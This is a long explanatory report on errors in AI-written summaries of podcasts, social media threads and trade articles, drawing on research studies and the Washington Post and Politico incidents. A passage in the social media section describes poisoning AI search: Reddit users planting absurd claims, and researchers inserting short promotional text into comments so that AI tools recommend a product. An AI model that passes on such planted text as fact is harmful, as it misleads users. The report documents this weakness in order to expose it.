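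This is one of the easier errors to prevent. A reader of the blog suggested that transcription software should take names from the episode's description. Koenecke and colleagues mention that Whisper already accepts a prompt listing words it often gets wrong, so the dental podcast could supply its guests' names and the steriliser model.

### Who said what

Speaker labelling often fails when people talk in quick succession. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a recorded meeting. One person offered to explain something, a second said "Yeah", and a third asked whether the first had annotated the code nicely. The first replied, "Oh yeah", and began to describe the state of the code. The software merged all four turns and attributed them to the second person.

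Such mergers happen because live speech recognition usually divides a recording where it detects a pause, and people often answer without pausing. He and colleagues wrote software that compares voices word by word and splits a stretch where the speaker seems to change. In the example, the software separated the reply from the question but still credited the wrong person with the offer to explain.

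They therefore let participants correct the record during the meeting. The system shows a short running summary, and anyone who notices a mistake can point it out, for instance by saying that Rosa, not Sara, mentioned a risk. A language model finds the passage and changes the speaker label, and the software stores the corrected stretch as a new sample of Rosa's voice. In simulated meetings, with another language model supplying the corrections, the system reduced the total labelling error by 32% and the time credited to the wrong speaker by 53%.

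The simulation assumed that participants knew who had said what. A podcast host also knows and could correct a transcript before publishing it, but someone who reads only a summary doesn't know. The percentages may also differ for podcasts, because software that processes a finished episode can use the whole recording, while live software has to label speech immediately.

The usual measure of labelling accuracy is the share of speaking time that the software misses or assigns to the wrong person. Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues (2025), in *Afrispeech-Dialog*, tested three labelling tools on 30 staged conversations in African-accented English, each with two speakers. The tools' error rates across all the recordings were 16%, 21% and 27%. The rates ranged from 31% to 58% on medical consultations and from 12% to 20% on general conversations, which are the closest to a podcast.

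An error rate of 12% amounts to about seven minutes of an hour's talk. Much of that may be harmless, because the test counted every "yes" and "okay" spoken over someone else. On a set of recorded meetings, one tool's error rate fell from 24.8% to 4.6% when researchers ignored overlapping speech. A summary of a calm interview may therefore have few wrong labels, while four friends talking over one another could be much harder to label. Accents also matter. Sanni and colleagues report that the tools generally did worse on their recordings than on recordings of native accents.

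### Ten ways to misreport a conversation

Even with a perfect transcript, a conversation is harder to summarise than an article, because the summary has to turn "I" and "you" into names and combine remarks that may be far apart. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) classifies the errors that can result. The first five types in the table concern speakers and turns, and the rest concern what someone says within a turn. The examples are based on Anna and Ben's exchange.

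| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong turn sequence | Ben warns about other lots, and Anna replies that everyone else can carry on as normal |
| Missed turn | The summary gives Anna's remark but leaves out Ben's answer |
| Speaker misattribution | Anna suspects the glue |
| Speaker identity bias | The summary calls Ben British, although nobody mentioned his nationality |
| Viewpoint distortion | The summary states as a fact that the glue is to blame |
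| Wrong linking | Ben says the glue affects only one lot |
| Changed meaning | Ben says that other lots are faulty, not that they could be |
| Extrinsic conversation | Ben says he has repaired three leaking machines |
| Extrinsic context | The summary adds that Ben is cautious because of his training |
| Missed conversation | The summary includes Ben's warning but not his suspicion about the glue |

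Some of these errors reverse the impression a listener would get. In the first example, every statement is attributed to the right speaker, but Anna now seems to dismiss Ben's warning after hearing it.

To see how often each type of error occurs, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B summarise 192 written chats between a person and an AI assistant. Two trained annotators checked every summary for each type.

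| Result | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| Left out at least one detail | 73.4% |
| Added, changed or misplaced something | 70.3% |
| Left out at least one whole turn | 29.7% |
| Presented a speaker's statement as fact | 20.8% |
| Made an assumption about a speaker's identity | 0% |

The 73.4% means little because it counts even trivial details. The 70.3% is more serious, although it includes small changes of wording. In the breakdown, 24% of the summaries confused the speakers or the order of turns, even though each chat had only two participants and the transcript correctly labelled them "Human" and "Assistant".

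Most of the turns the summaries missed came from the middle of a chat. Added material tended to come at the end of the summary, where the model often finished with its own comment. Claims presented as facts were most common at the beginning. Many chats opened with a person explaining why they needed help, and the summary repeated the explanation as if someone had verified it.

None of the chats was a podcast, and none had more than 20 turns. A two-hour interview gives a model far more opportunities to confuse speakers or skip something, and its transcript is likely to contain errors. A current model might make fewer mistakes than Llama 3.3, which dates from 2024. The risk of presenting claims as facts seems particularly high for niche podcasts, whose guests often speculate about their field and sometimes sell the products they are discussing.

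Automatic checking helped only a little. Ramnath and colleagues asked four language models to find the errors, using a measure on which guessing scores 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best on speaker misattribution, at 73%, and GPT-5 scored 71%. No model scored above 55% on changed meaning. The researchers suggest that the models may count as acceptable some changes in meaning that people would not.

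### Podcasts that models write

Google's NotebookLM can turn uploaded documents into a conversation between two synthetic hosts. Similar tools have spread to ordinary listening apps. Spotify's help page *Personal Podcasts* covers a feature, still in testing, that lets users describe the episode they want, upload files, or connect their email and calendar. A subscriber could turn a dental newsletter into an episode for the drive to work. *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (Chappell, 2025) cites a finding by Edison Research, which tracks the podcast industry, that one in five podcast listeners has heard an AI-narrated podcast.

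The conversational format encourages a model to add material. Synthetic hosts react to each other, offer everyday examples and ask questions that are not in the document. If one host asks, "So should everyone stop using these machines?" and the other replies, "Better safe than sorry," they have given advice that is not in the newsletter.

Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026) give a milder example in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*. They gave NotebookLM a well-known 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. The podcast mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy, which is correct but unfaithful to the paper, because ChatGPT appeared five years later. A listener could wrongly conclude that the original researchers had predicted ChatGPT.

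To measure how often podcasts depart from their sources, Dutta and colleagues collected 1,500 documents of between 2 and 50 pages. These were research papers, medical articles, legal texts, government reports and company reports, with 300 of each. Five language models wrote scripts in which a host questioned an expert. GPT-4o then compared every turn with the document and gave it a score:

| Score | Meaning |
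|---|---|
| 5 | The document explicitly supports every claim and question |
| 4 | It supports the main claims, and the turn adds only very minor inferences |
| 3 | The turn has some connection to the document but includes unsupported claims or examples |
| 2 | The turn makes several significant unsupported claims |
| 1 | The turn contradicts the document or has nothing to do with it |

GPT-4o's own scripts had the highest average, 3.89, followed by Qwen2.5 32B's at 3.75. Larger models weren't always better, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did about as well as the Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion. Across the five models, scripts based on government reports averaged 4.05, while those based on research papers averaged 3.38.

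The researchers suggest that a model's existing knowledge of a field affects how closely it follows a document. A model trained on a lot of text about a scientific topic has more to add. If so, a podcast about an obscure steriliser part might stay closer to its source than one about a famous discovery. This is speculation, because the study included no newsletters or trade titles.

Very different episodes can average around 3.9. An episode with nine turns scored 4 and one scored 3 averages 3.9, and would contain little that could mislead anyone. An episode with seven turns scored 5, one scored 2 and two scored 1 has the same average, but three of its ten turns would be mostly or completely unsupported. Dutta and colleagues do not report how often each pattern occurred.

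To check the judge, the researchers had ten students score 328 of the turns. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the students', where 1 is a perfect match, which was much better than older software that looks for shared words. Because the judge, GPT-4o, was also grading its own scripts, the researchers repeated the comparison with a Qwen model as the judge. It also rated GPT-4o's scripts above Qwen's.

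The scoring may be too strict for some purposes. It penalises a host's question about why pollution matters if the document doesn't discuss that, although few listeners would mistake such a question for a finding. More importantly, all the models date from 2024, so the averages are a poor guide to podcasts made with the models of late 2026.

GPT-4o's scripts also scored 4.81 out of 5 for covering the documents' important points, so its podcasts included nearly all of them, along with material from outside the documents. Llama's scripts were about as faithful as those of the larger Qwen models but scored only 2.75 for coverage.

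### Catch and repair

Dutta and colleagues also developed a way to correct a script while a model is writing it, which they call *catch-n-repair*:

1. The main model writes the next turn of the conversation.
2. A smaller model compares the turn with the document and classifies it as faithful or unfaithful.
3. If the turn is unfaithful, the main model rewrites it using only facts stated in the document.
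4. The corrected turn goes into the script before the main model continues, so later turns do not build on the mistake.

To create unfaithful turns for training the smaller model, the researchers instructed a Llama model to add outside knowledge and plausible details to its scripts, then had it score the results. This produced about 27,000 labelled turns, roughly a third of them unfaithful.

They tested the method on 40 other documents. Half were of the same five kinds as before, and the rest were of new kinds, such as examination material and texts about business practices. With the method, GPT-4o's average rose from 4.2 to 4.4 on the familiar kinds and from 4.0 to 4.4 on the new ones. Across all five models, scores rose by about 5% on the familiar kinds and 10% on the new ones. Coverage usually fell by no more than 0.2 points. The method still improved every model's scores when a Qwen model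 did the grading.

The smaller model often misjudges a turn, so the method cannot catch every error. It scored 67 out of 100 for unfaithful turns on a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms. It also reads only the first part of very long documents, so it could flag a correct statement whose support comes near the end. The method works on scripts before any audio exists, so it cannot catch a synthetic voice mispronouncing a drug's name or stressing the wrong word.

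The corrected scripts may also be a little duller. In one script based on an environmental science course, the host originally asked a broad question about human effects on the environment. After the correction, the host described what the course material covered. For a publisher, a less lively podcast is probably worth it if it stops giving advice that the article didn't contain.

Specialists can also judge podcasts about their own field, and may notice subtle distortions that a general-purpose judge would miss. According to Pittwire (2026), a University of Pittsburgh publication, Ian Flynn and Sean Peters turned three published papers into NotebookLM podcasts and set out the advantages and drawbacks for planetary scientists. But three papers are too few to show how often a tool makes mistakes, and the results apply only to NotebookLM as it was in 2025.

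### The Washington Post's personalised podcasts

The most closely watched AI podcast from a news organisation is "Your Personal Podcast", which The Washington Post released in its app on 10 December 2025. An episode lasts four to eight minutes and covers about four stories, none for more than two minutes. Two synthetic hosts take turns summarising the news and chat about it. ElevenLabs supplied the voices, and the project took about six months, according to Digiday.

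The Post had built in some checks. Bailey Kattleman, the paper's head of product and design, told Chappell that one language model turned each article into a short script and a second checked the script for accuracy. The product team also scored episodes on factual accuracy, attribution, tone and engagement. A note in the app advised listeners to check information against the original articles.

Staff found errors within two days, four people at the paper told Semafor (Tani, 2025, *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*). Some were mispronunciations, but others changed the journalism. The podcasts invented quotes, credited real quotes to the wrong person and added commentary that the articles did not contain. In some cases the hosts presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's position. The head of standards, Karen Pensiero, told colleagues that the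 mistakes were "frustrating for all of us", and one editor called for the Post to withdraw the tool immediately.

The company knew about the problem before the launch. A second article, *'Iterate through'* (Tani, 2025), described an internal review of three rounds of tests. In each round, testers judged between 68% and 84% of scripts unpublishable. The review concluded that further small changes to the model's instructions were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes without introducing more risk". The product team still recommended going ahead, with a label warning that the podcast was unfinished and could contain errors.

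Testers were told to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, and one questionable sentence could presumably be enough, so these figures aren't error rates in the usual sense. The results are also less unusual than they sound, since nearly three-quarters of the browser summaries in the 2026 audit contained at least one sentence that the article didn't fully support. The two tests used different standards, but both suggest that a short AI text about the news often contains something a careful editor would change.

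The Post defended the launch as a normal way to develop software. A spokesperson told Tani that products go through research, design and a public test, and that only successful ones get a full launch. Some members of the product team regarded errors as part of testing. A product executive at a rival company thought the idea was justified because users often ask for personalised news.

This defence is reasonable for faults that a company can find and fix during a test. It is weaker here because, according to the Post's own review, further small adjustments were unlikely to help much. The testers were also ordinary listeners, who would have had to compare each episode with the articles to notice an invented quote. Audio makes this harder because it has no quotation marks to show where a speaker's exact words begin.

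The newsroom's union also objected, asking why a podcast should meet a lower standard than a printed story, for which the Post publishes a correction if it contains an error. Personalised podcasts are difficult to correct because each listener may hear a different selection of stories and episodes change during the day, so the paper would need to know who had heard the mistake.

The errors became public because the Post's staff knew the original stories and were willing to talk about the mistakes. If a reader uses a general podcast tool to turn a small trade newsletter into audio, the newsletter's editor will probably never hear the result.

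Two months after the launch, the Post cut about a third of its staff and closed *Post Reports*, its main podcast with human hosts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Washington Post Cuts to Eliminate Sports, Book Sections* (2026). The show had been reaching almost half a million people a month. The cuts left the audio department "all but eliminated", according to Podnews' *'Post Reports' cancelled amid massive layoffs*. Kattleman had said at the launch that the AI podcast would supplement the paper's other audio, not replace it. The Post was trying to reduce its losses and also closed its sports and books sections, so the cuts do not prove that the AI podcast replaced the other audio.

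The AI podcast outlasted the human one and was still an experiment in May 2026. The Post does not seem to have published any later test results, so outsiders cannot tell whether its scripts pass more often now than before the launch.

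## Summaries of social media discussions

Hundreds of people may comment on a single social media post, and an AI summary turns their comments into one account of what "users say". Even if every statement in the summary matches some of the comments, it can mislead readers about how many commenters hold a view and what those commenters know about the subject.

### From many posts to one paragraph

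Suppose the steriliser manufacturer releases a redesigned door seal. A dental supplier announces it on Facebook, and 100 people comment. Seventy expect the new seal to stop the leaks, and 20 would wait for an independent test. The other 10, the only ones who have fitted it, say it leaks.

To summarise a discussion like this, software typically selects some of the comments, groups similar ones and has a language model describe the groups.

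If the software picks 20 of the 100 comments at random, there is roughly a 10% chance that it misses all ten reports of leaks. Picking the comments with the most likes may be riskier, because a joke can easily get more likes than a report about a seal. Without dates, a comment from the day of the announcement, which can only be a guess, looks the same as one from someone who fitted the seal a month later.

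The meaning of a reply often depends on the comment it answers. "Ours too" reports a leak if it answers "Ours dripped within a week", but is praise if it answers "Ours works perfectly". The software may also mistake irony for praise when a comment contains only positive words, as in "Brilliant seal, our floor has never been cleaner".

Copied comments make it hard to tell how many people hold each view. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 25 million comments on its plan to change internet rules, many of them from mass campaigns that supplied the text, according to Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) in *DOCKET*. The researchers analysed public comments on regulations by grouping near-identical ones and using representative examples from each group. This keeps a campaign from dominating the analysis. But a summary based on such groups has to state how many people sent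 each text, or readers won't be able to tell whether a view has one supporter or a million.

An AI summary may replace numbers with "some" or "many", and names and job titles with "users". Readers then can't tell whether a comment about sterilisers came from an engineer who services them or from someone with no experience of them.

### Three summaries of the same comments

If the model has 100 words to describe the discussion of the new seal, it could divide them among the three views in several ways.

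| Summary | Words on "it will work" | Words on "wait for a test" | Words on "it leaks" | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority only | 100 | 0 | 0 | Everyone trusts the new seal |
| Equal space | 33 | 33 | 33 | Opinion is evenly split, and many buyers have had leaks |
| Proportional | 70 | 20 | 10 | Most people are happy, and a few have been unlucky |

The proportional summary gives the most accurate picture of opinion, but it could still mislead a practice manager. All ten commenters who had fitted the seal reported a leak, but ten complaints in 100 comments look like a 10% failure rate. Exact numbers wouldn't help unless the summary also made clear that only those ten had fitted the seal.

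A better summary would be "All ten commenters who had fitted the new seal said it leaked. The other 90 had not used it." This gives most of the space to a tenth of the comments. It still doesn't show how often the seal fails, because people with a leak are more likely to comment than people without one. The only evidence that the ten commenters fitted the seal is their own claim, and a competitor could have written some of the complaints.

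Proportions are more useful when the question is about preference. If the supplier had asked whether its next training day should be online or in person, each answer would have counted equally and readers would have needed mostly the totals. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) found that readers could tell fair summaries from unfair ones, but that their reasons depended on the context.

Models may also give too little weight to first-hand experience. Spangher and colleagues had models comment on proposed US regulations, and the models' comments lacked the specific detail and arguments from lived experience that members of the public provided. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched real comments. The models were writing their own comments rather than summarising other people's, so this is only indirect evidence that a summary would drop the ten reports of leaks. The question matters in practice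 because at least seven US federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse public comments.

### How researchers measure fairness

*Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to systematically define and measure fairness in summaries that language models write in their own words. Under *ratio fairness*, each group's share of the summary matches its share of the source, while under *equal fairness* every group gets the same share. The researchers used ratio fairness in their tests because a summary is supposed to reflect its source.

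Their software first estimates how much of a summary comes from each group's posts. It then applies this rule:

*a group is underrepresented if its share of the summary < 0.8 × its share of the source*

A summary counts as unfair if it underrepresents even one group. The 0.8 threshold is adjustable, and Zhang and colleagues suggest a high value for political opinions and a lower one for product reviews.

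Since this test gives the same verdict on a slight imbalance and a severe one, they also calculated an average shortfall. It adds up the percentage points by which groups fall short of their share of the source and divides the total by the number of groups. If all the comments about the seal are equally long, the three summaries score as follows:

| Summary | Verdict | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
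| Majority only | Unfair | (20 + 10) ÷ 3 = 10 points |
| Equal space | Unfair | 37 ÷ 3 ≈ 12 points |
| Proportional | Fair | 0 points |

The equal-space summary scores worse than the one that never mentions leaks, because it takes so much space from the majority. But the equal-space summary is more useful to someone about to buy the seal. The measure also counts words, not people, so one person who writes at length has more weight than several who write briefly.

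Another approach is to count distinct opinions. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) had people list the positive and negative opinions in a set of product reviews and check how many of each a summary mentioned. A summary with 80% of the negative opinions and 50% of the positive ones leans negative. One with 60% of the negative and 70% of the positive leans positive, but is fairer because the gap is smaller. This method would reward a summary for mentioning the leaks at all, but the result would be the same whether ten people had reported them or only one.

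### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues tested how fairly nine models from 2023 or earlier summarised tweets, reviews and transcripts. GPT-4's summaries were unfair for about 75% of the Amazon review sets, 80% of the sets of tweets about the 2016 US election and 39% of the Yelp review sets.

These rates make the imbalances sound worse than they usually were. Each Amazon set had only eight reviews, which the researchers divided by star rating into as many as five groups, so a short summary could easily give one group too little space. GPT-4's average shortfall on these sets was 5.5 percentage points.

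Human-written summaries did no better overall. Zhang and colleagues compared 100 of them with GPT-3.5 summaries, using three methods of matching text to its source. The human summaries were unfair more often by two of the methods and slightly less often by the third.

Adding a definition of fairness to the instructions reduced GPT-3.5's share of unfair summaries of the election tweets from 73% to 67%. Summaries of tweets about the allergy drug Claritin were fairer at three sentences than at one or five. The Claritin tweets are the closest material in the study to a specialist discussion, although people who tweet about a common drug may not be specialists.

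More recent models still represent minority opinions less well than majority ones. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarised written answers to questions about public issues. The researchers scored the summaries with a small model trained on people's ratings of how well a summary represented an opinion they had written themselves.

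For two of the questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, they collected 1,000 answers each. They defined minorities in two ways:

- Some participants said that their opinion differed from that of most Americans. On a scale from 0 to 1, summaries represented these people's answers less well than the others by up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI.
- Software picked out answers that differed most from others with the same position or topic. The average gap was 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI.

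When the researchers chose people at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the groups doesn't explain the result. The two kinds of minority overlapped by less than 10%. People who felt outnumbered often expressed common opinions hesitantly, while those with unusual answers, including one who used AI to help ferment kombucha, often didn't realise they were unusual.

The gaps are small but not trivial. On overall quality, which also covered informativeness, neutrality and suitability for policymaking, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07. The scores are rough, however, because the scoring model's judgements correlated with people's at only about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model.

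Summaries improved as the models received more answers, up to about 100, and then levelled off. Giving a model thousands of comments may therefore do little to improve its summary. The order of the answers made no meaningful difference.

Participants answered each question alone, so the test included no replies, and it did not cover specialist forums. Real discussions are probably harder to summarise. On a small forum, a model may be able to read the whole thread, which would avoid sampling losses, but members may also rely more on jargon and old jokes.

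An opinion's political leaning can affect whether an AI summary includes it. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* cites an experiment in which GPT-2, BART and T5, all small models that predate current chatbots, favoured left-of-centre positions when summarising opinions from social media. Using a larger model may not help. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found that larger models weren't necessarily fairer, though it evaluated political bias in summaries of news articles rather than posts.

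One possible remedy is to have the model count before it writes. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) adapted a finding from psychology that people reason better about frequencies, such as "7 out of 10", than about abstract probabilities. Its frequency-based instructions made summaries of opinions fairer, especially with larger models. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that smaller models may struggle with the counting. Even an accurate count would only reproduce the proportional summary of the seal discussion, so the model would also need to record who had used the product.

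### Jokes taken as fact

The best-known mistakes date from 2024, after X (formerly Twitter) had begun to show paying users news summaries by its chatbot Grok. According to Quartz, Grok wrote a headline and a paragraph from the latest posts, and had trouble recognising jokes. After basketball fans joked that a player was "throwing bricks", slang for missing shots, Grok reported that he had vandalised houses. Gizmodo found that Grok had also used the satirical site The Onion as a source.

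In 2024, Google's AI Overviews recommended putting glue on pizza, which 404 Media traced to a joke a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier. Readers who saw the post's age and author might have doubted it, but the overview presented the joke as ordinary cooking advice. When reporters from Fortune (2024) later searched for pizza, cheese and glue, no overview appeared. Google told them it was refining when and how it showed overviews and making technical changes to improve the answers.

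Similar mistakes have continued. In June 2025 the Canadian comedian Janel Comeau found Google's and Meta's AI producing the false claim that Cape Breton Island had its own time zone, 12 minutes ahead of mainland Nova Scotia. Both had taken it from her article in The Beaverton, a satirical publication, as Daily Hive and a mailing list post by @dashdashado (2025) describe.

In June 2026 DuckDuckGo's Search Assist displayed a false claim that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group with about 45,000 subscribers who post absurd claims to mislead AI systems, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. The answer cited a false news article and an unrelated ABC News report. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, DuckDuckGo said its software had been "deliberately tricked", and it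 corrected the result and planned further updates.

These two cases need different defences. Comeau's readers know that The Beaverton is satire, and a list of satirical publications would have caught the error. The members of r/poisonai wrote their posts for machines and wanted them to look like news. A specialist forum's running joke may be harder to detect than either, because it is on no list and only regulars understand it.

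Advertisers can manipulate AI summaries of social media discussions by planting promotional text in comments. Researchers at Cornell University simulated this by adding such text to copies of Reddit comments before AI search tools read them, as 404 Media reported in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* (2026). In one test, they added a restaurant recommendation to a comment about food in Austin. The AI then called the restaurant "highly recommended" and linked to the thread. As few as 13 words could be enough, particularly if they resembled the user's question. Because this was a simulation, it doesn't show how long such comments would survive on Reddit, where moderators remove spam.

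The tools in that study drew nearly a quarter of their citations from sites with user-written content. One of the researchers said the models treated a random Reddit comment almost the same as an article on a government website. A manufacturer could therefore add a line of praise to a thread about its new seal, and an AI answer might present that praise as the forum's opinion.

### Summaries on the platforms themselves

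Social platforms now offer summaries of their users' posts. Meta has added them to comments on Facebook posts, and YouTube has tested a version that sorts comments by topic, according to Social Media Today. YouTube has also given video creators an AI search tool that finds comments by topic, meaning or emotion, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube's AI comment management tools help creators scale without moderation teams*.

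Reddit Answers, which responds to questions using Reddit posts, grew from 1 million weekly users in early 2025 to 15 million by the end of the year, according to Data Phoenix. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, considers the site especially good at questions where "the answer actually is multiple perspectives from lots of people". Representing minorities fairly in a summary matters most for these questions.

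There seems to be no independent audit of the accuracy of these discussion summaries. The browser audit by Xia and colleagues covered news articles, each of which has a single text to check against. Independent research on Grok has looked at its use for fact-checking. A working paper described by Indicator counted 447,083 posts on X between March and September 2025 that asked Grok to fact-check other posts. The count shows how much people rely on Grok but doesn't measure how well it summarises discussions.

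The platforms' own checks are limited. Meta lets users give feedback on a summary's accuracy, but someone who hasn't read the comments can't know what is missing. Moderators may notice more, but they can't always act on it. Slashdot (2025) reports that in October 2025 Reddit Answers displayed dangerous health posts in r/familymedicine, a medical forum, and that its moderators couldn't switch the feature off. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

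An audit would need the full discussion as it stood when the model wrote the summary, including replies, dates and any comments that users later deleted. It would also need a record of which comments the model received. Without that record, researchers couldn't tell whether the ten reports of leaks disappeared during sampling or during writing. Outsiders can save a public thread, but only the platform can see what it passed to the model.

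Summaries can also change the discussion they describe. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, ran two experiments on simulated social media sites. People who saw AI summaries wrote better comments, with no consistent increase in toxicity, but they engaged less with the threads. Their comments also became more similar to the summaries. If a platform updates its summary as comments arrive, an early summary that omits the leaks could therefore make later comments less likely to mention them, leaving even fewer reports for the next summary to draw on. The experiments did not test this.

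## Summaries of the trade press

A small change of wording in a summary of a trade article can lead to an expensive mistake, because trade press readers know the field and may act on a single date or figure. Trade articles should still be easier to summarise than forum threads, since one reporter writes the article, an editor usually checks it, and the main facts come first.

### Terms, figures and paywalls

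Many trade terms have narrower meanings than they do in everyday speech. In the United States, for example, the regulator "clears" a medical device that closely resembles one already on sale, but "approves" a high-risk device only after reviewing evidence that it is safe and effective. If a summary of an article about a steriliser changes "cleared" to "approved", buyers may think the device has passed a stricter review than it has.

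Figures often depend on a date or a definition. Suppose suppliers sold 100 sterilisers in the first quarter of 2025, 125 in the last quarter of that year and 115 in the first quarter of 2026. The latest sales were 15% higher than a year earlier but 8% lower than in the previous quarter. If a trade report gives both comparisons but the summary keeps only "sales fell 8%", a supplier may cut its next order even though demand has grown over the year. The figures also depend on whether "sold" means ordered, delivered or paid for.

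Many trade titles charge for everything beyond the headline and opening paragraph. A summary based only on this free part can't include a condition stated later in the article. Large publishers can address this by negotiating licensing deals. In December 2023 the German publisher Axel Springer, which owns Politico, Business Insider, Bild and Welt, signed one with OpenAI. It lets ChatGPT summarise their subscriber-only articles, according to a post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI partners with major news publisher Axel Springer*. The publisher of a small dental newsletter is unlikely to have such a deal.

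### How an old rule becomes current advice

Trade publications often leave old articles online unchanged after the facts have changed. Someone browsing the archive can see each article's date, but an AI system that searches by topic may ignore it.

Suppose a regulator required dental practices to keep steriliser records for two years, then raised the period to five years in January 2026. The dental newsletter published a guide to the old rule in 2022, answered a reader's question about it in 2023 and ran a short news item on the change. In 2026 a practice manager asks the newsletter's chatbot, "How long do I have to keep steriliser records?" The system works as follows:

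1. Software has already split the archive into passages and represented the meaning of each one as a list of numbers.
2. It converts the question in the same way and scores every passage by how closely it matches.
3. It gives the two passages with the highest scores to a language model.
4. The model writes an answer from them.

The scores in this table are invented:

| Article | Match with the question | Match after a discount for age |
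|---|---|---|
| 2022 guide, "How long must you keep steriliser records?" | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| 2023 reader's question about lost records | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 2026 news item, "Regulator extends retention period" | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The news item scores lowest because its wording differs most from the manager's. The model therefore receives only the old rule and answers "two years", with links to two articles. The answer matches both articles but is wrong.

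One remedy is to lower the scores of older passages. In the last column, a score halves for every four years of age, which puts the news item first. But this would also lower the score of a 2022 article about a rule that still applies. Marking the old articles as superseded and linking them to the new one would be more reliable, but an editor would have to do this after every change. The software also has to keep each passage's publication date, because "the rule takes effect next month" is misleading without it.

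AI systems use a lot of older material. The marketing site TechIntelPro reports that more than half of AI citations go to pages from the previous 11 months, which means a large minority go to older ones. Many old pages are still correct, so the figure doesn't show how often the answers are out of date.

### Politico's Report-Builder

In spring 2025 an outdated article seems to have caused this kind of error at Politico, which covers American politics and policy. Its premium-priced service, Politico Pro, sells detailed reporting to professionals. In March, Politico gave these subscribers Report-Builder, a tool developed with Capitol AI. A subscriber entered a topic, and the tool wrote a report of about 500 words from Politico's archive, with a headline and citations to its journalists' articles.

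According to *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025), one of the tool's reports began a sentence with "With the potential overturning of Roe v. Wade" and described Indiana lawmakers as considering a special session on abortion. The US Supreme Court had already overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected a right to abortion, in June 2022. The sentence would have been accurate in the weeks after Politico revealed the coming decision and before the court announced it, so the tool probably took it from an article written then.

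Ariel Wittenberg, a Politico journalist who chairs the union there, found other errors when she requested a report on the impact of President Biden's oil policies. She told the writer Brian Merchant, quoted in Techdirt's *Politico’s Rushed Adoption Of Half-Cooked ‘AI’ Continues To Go Terribly*, that every policy in it was Donald Trump's. The report also cited real articles by her colleagues, and she worried that readers would blame them for the confusion.

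Another employee asked what two nonexistent groups, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, were lobbying for. According to the tool's answer, the weavers wanted stronger data privacy and the plumbers supported a real bill to exempt tips from tax. Subscribers might ask about a small trade association that Politico had never covered, and they would have no easy way to tell whether the tool had invented the association's position.

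### The live summaries

Politico used an AI feature called Live Summaries to produce running coverage of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that autumn. During the convention, the feature misspelled the name of Kamala Harris's mother, and Politico removed the post without publishing a correction, according to Merchant. During the debate, it repeated JD Vance's phrase "illegal immigrants", which Politico's writers are not allowed to use.

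The union alleges that one summary also credited political actions to the wrong people and contained another barred term, "criminal migrants", as Roush (2025) reports in *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*.

### The dispute over editorial standards

Politico's union, the PEN Guild, took the outlet to arbitration, where an outside arbitrator settles a contract dispute. Their contract required Politico to give 60 days' notice and negotiate before introducing AI tools that would materially affect jobs. Any AI used in newsgathering had to meet the outlet's ethical standards "and involve human oversight", according to the clause reproduced in Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn’t Be Held To Any Sort Of Human*.

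At the hearing in July 2025, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz argued that Report-Builder was "outside the newsroom" and not subject to its standards, because product and engineering teams had built it and editors did not review its reports. *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) reports that, when asked whether he would publish some of the faulty reports as articles, he said no, because the way they presented the information did "not reflect reality". MediaPost also quotes him as saying, "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article."

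Politico had earlier told Tani that Report-Builder was a test version and that a customisable summary was the feature subscribers requested most. Management compared it to a search engine for Politico's reporting. The comparison is weak because a search engine shows readers the original articles, whereas Report-Builder wrote new text and put a headline on it. Calling it a test is fairer, since Politico did warn users, but subscribers were already receiving the reports as part of a professional service.

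On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico's use of both tools had broken the contract. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico had placed unedited live summaries at the top of its homepage and left factual errors uncorrected. He also found "glaring errors" in Report-Builder's reports and concluded that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match the accuracy and reliability of human work. A blog post by AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, adds that he rejected the "outside the newsroom" argument and treated summarising live events as newsgathering.

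*Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that Politico's chief executive and editor-in-chief told staff they respected the decision. They added that the media were changing fast and that Politico did not plan on "being left behind". In May 2026 the union announced that Politico had agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries (NewsGuild, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*).

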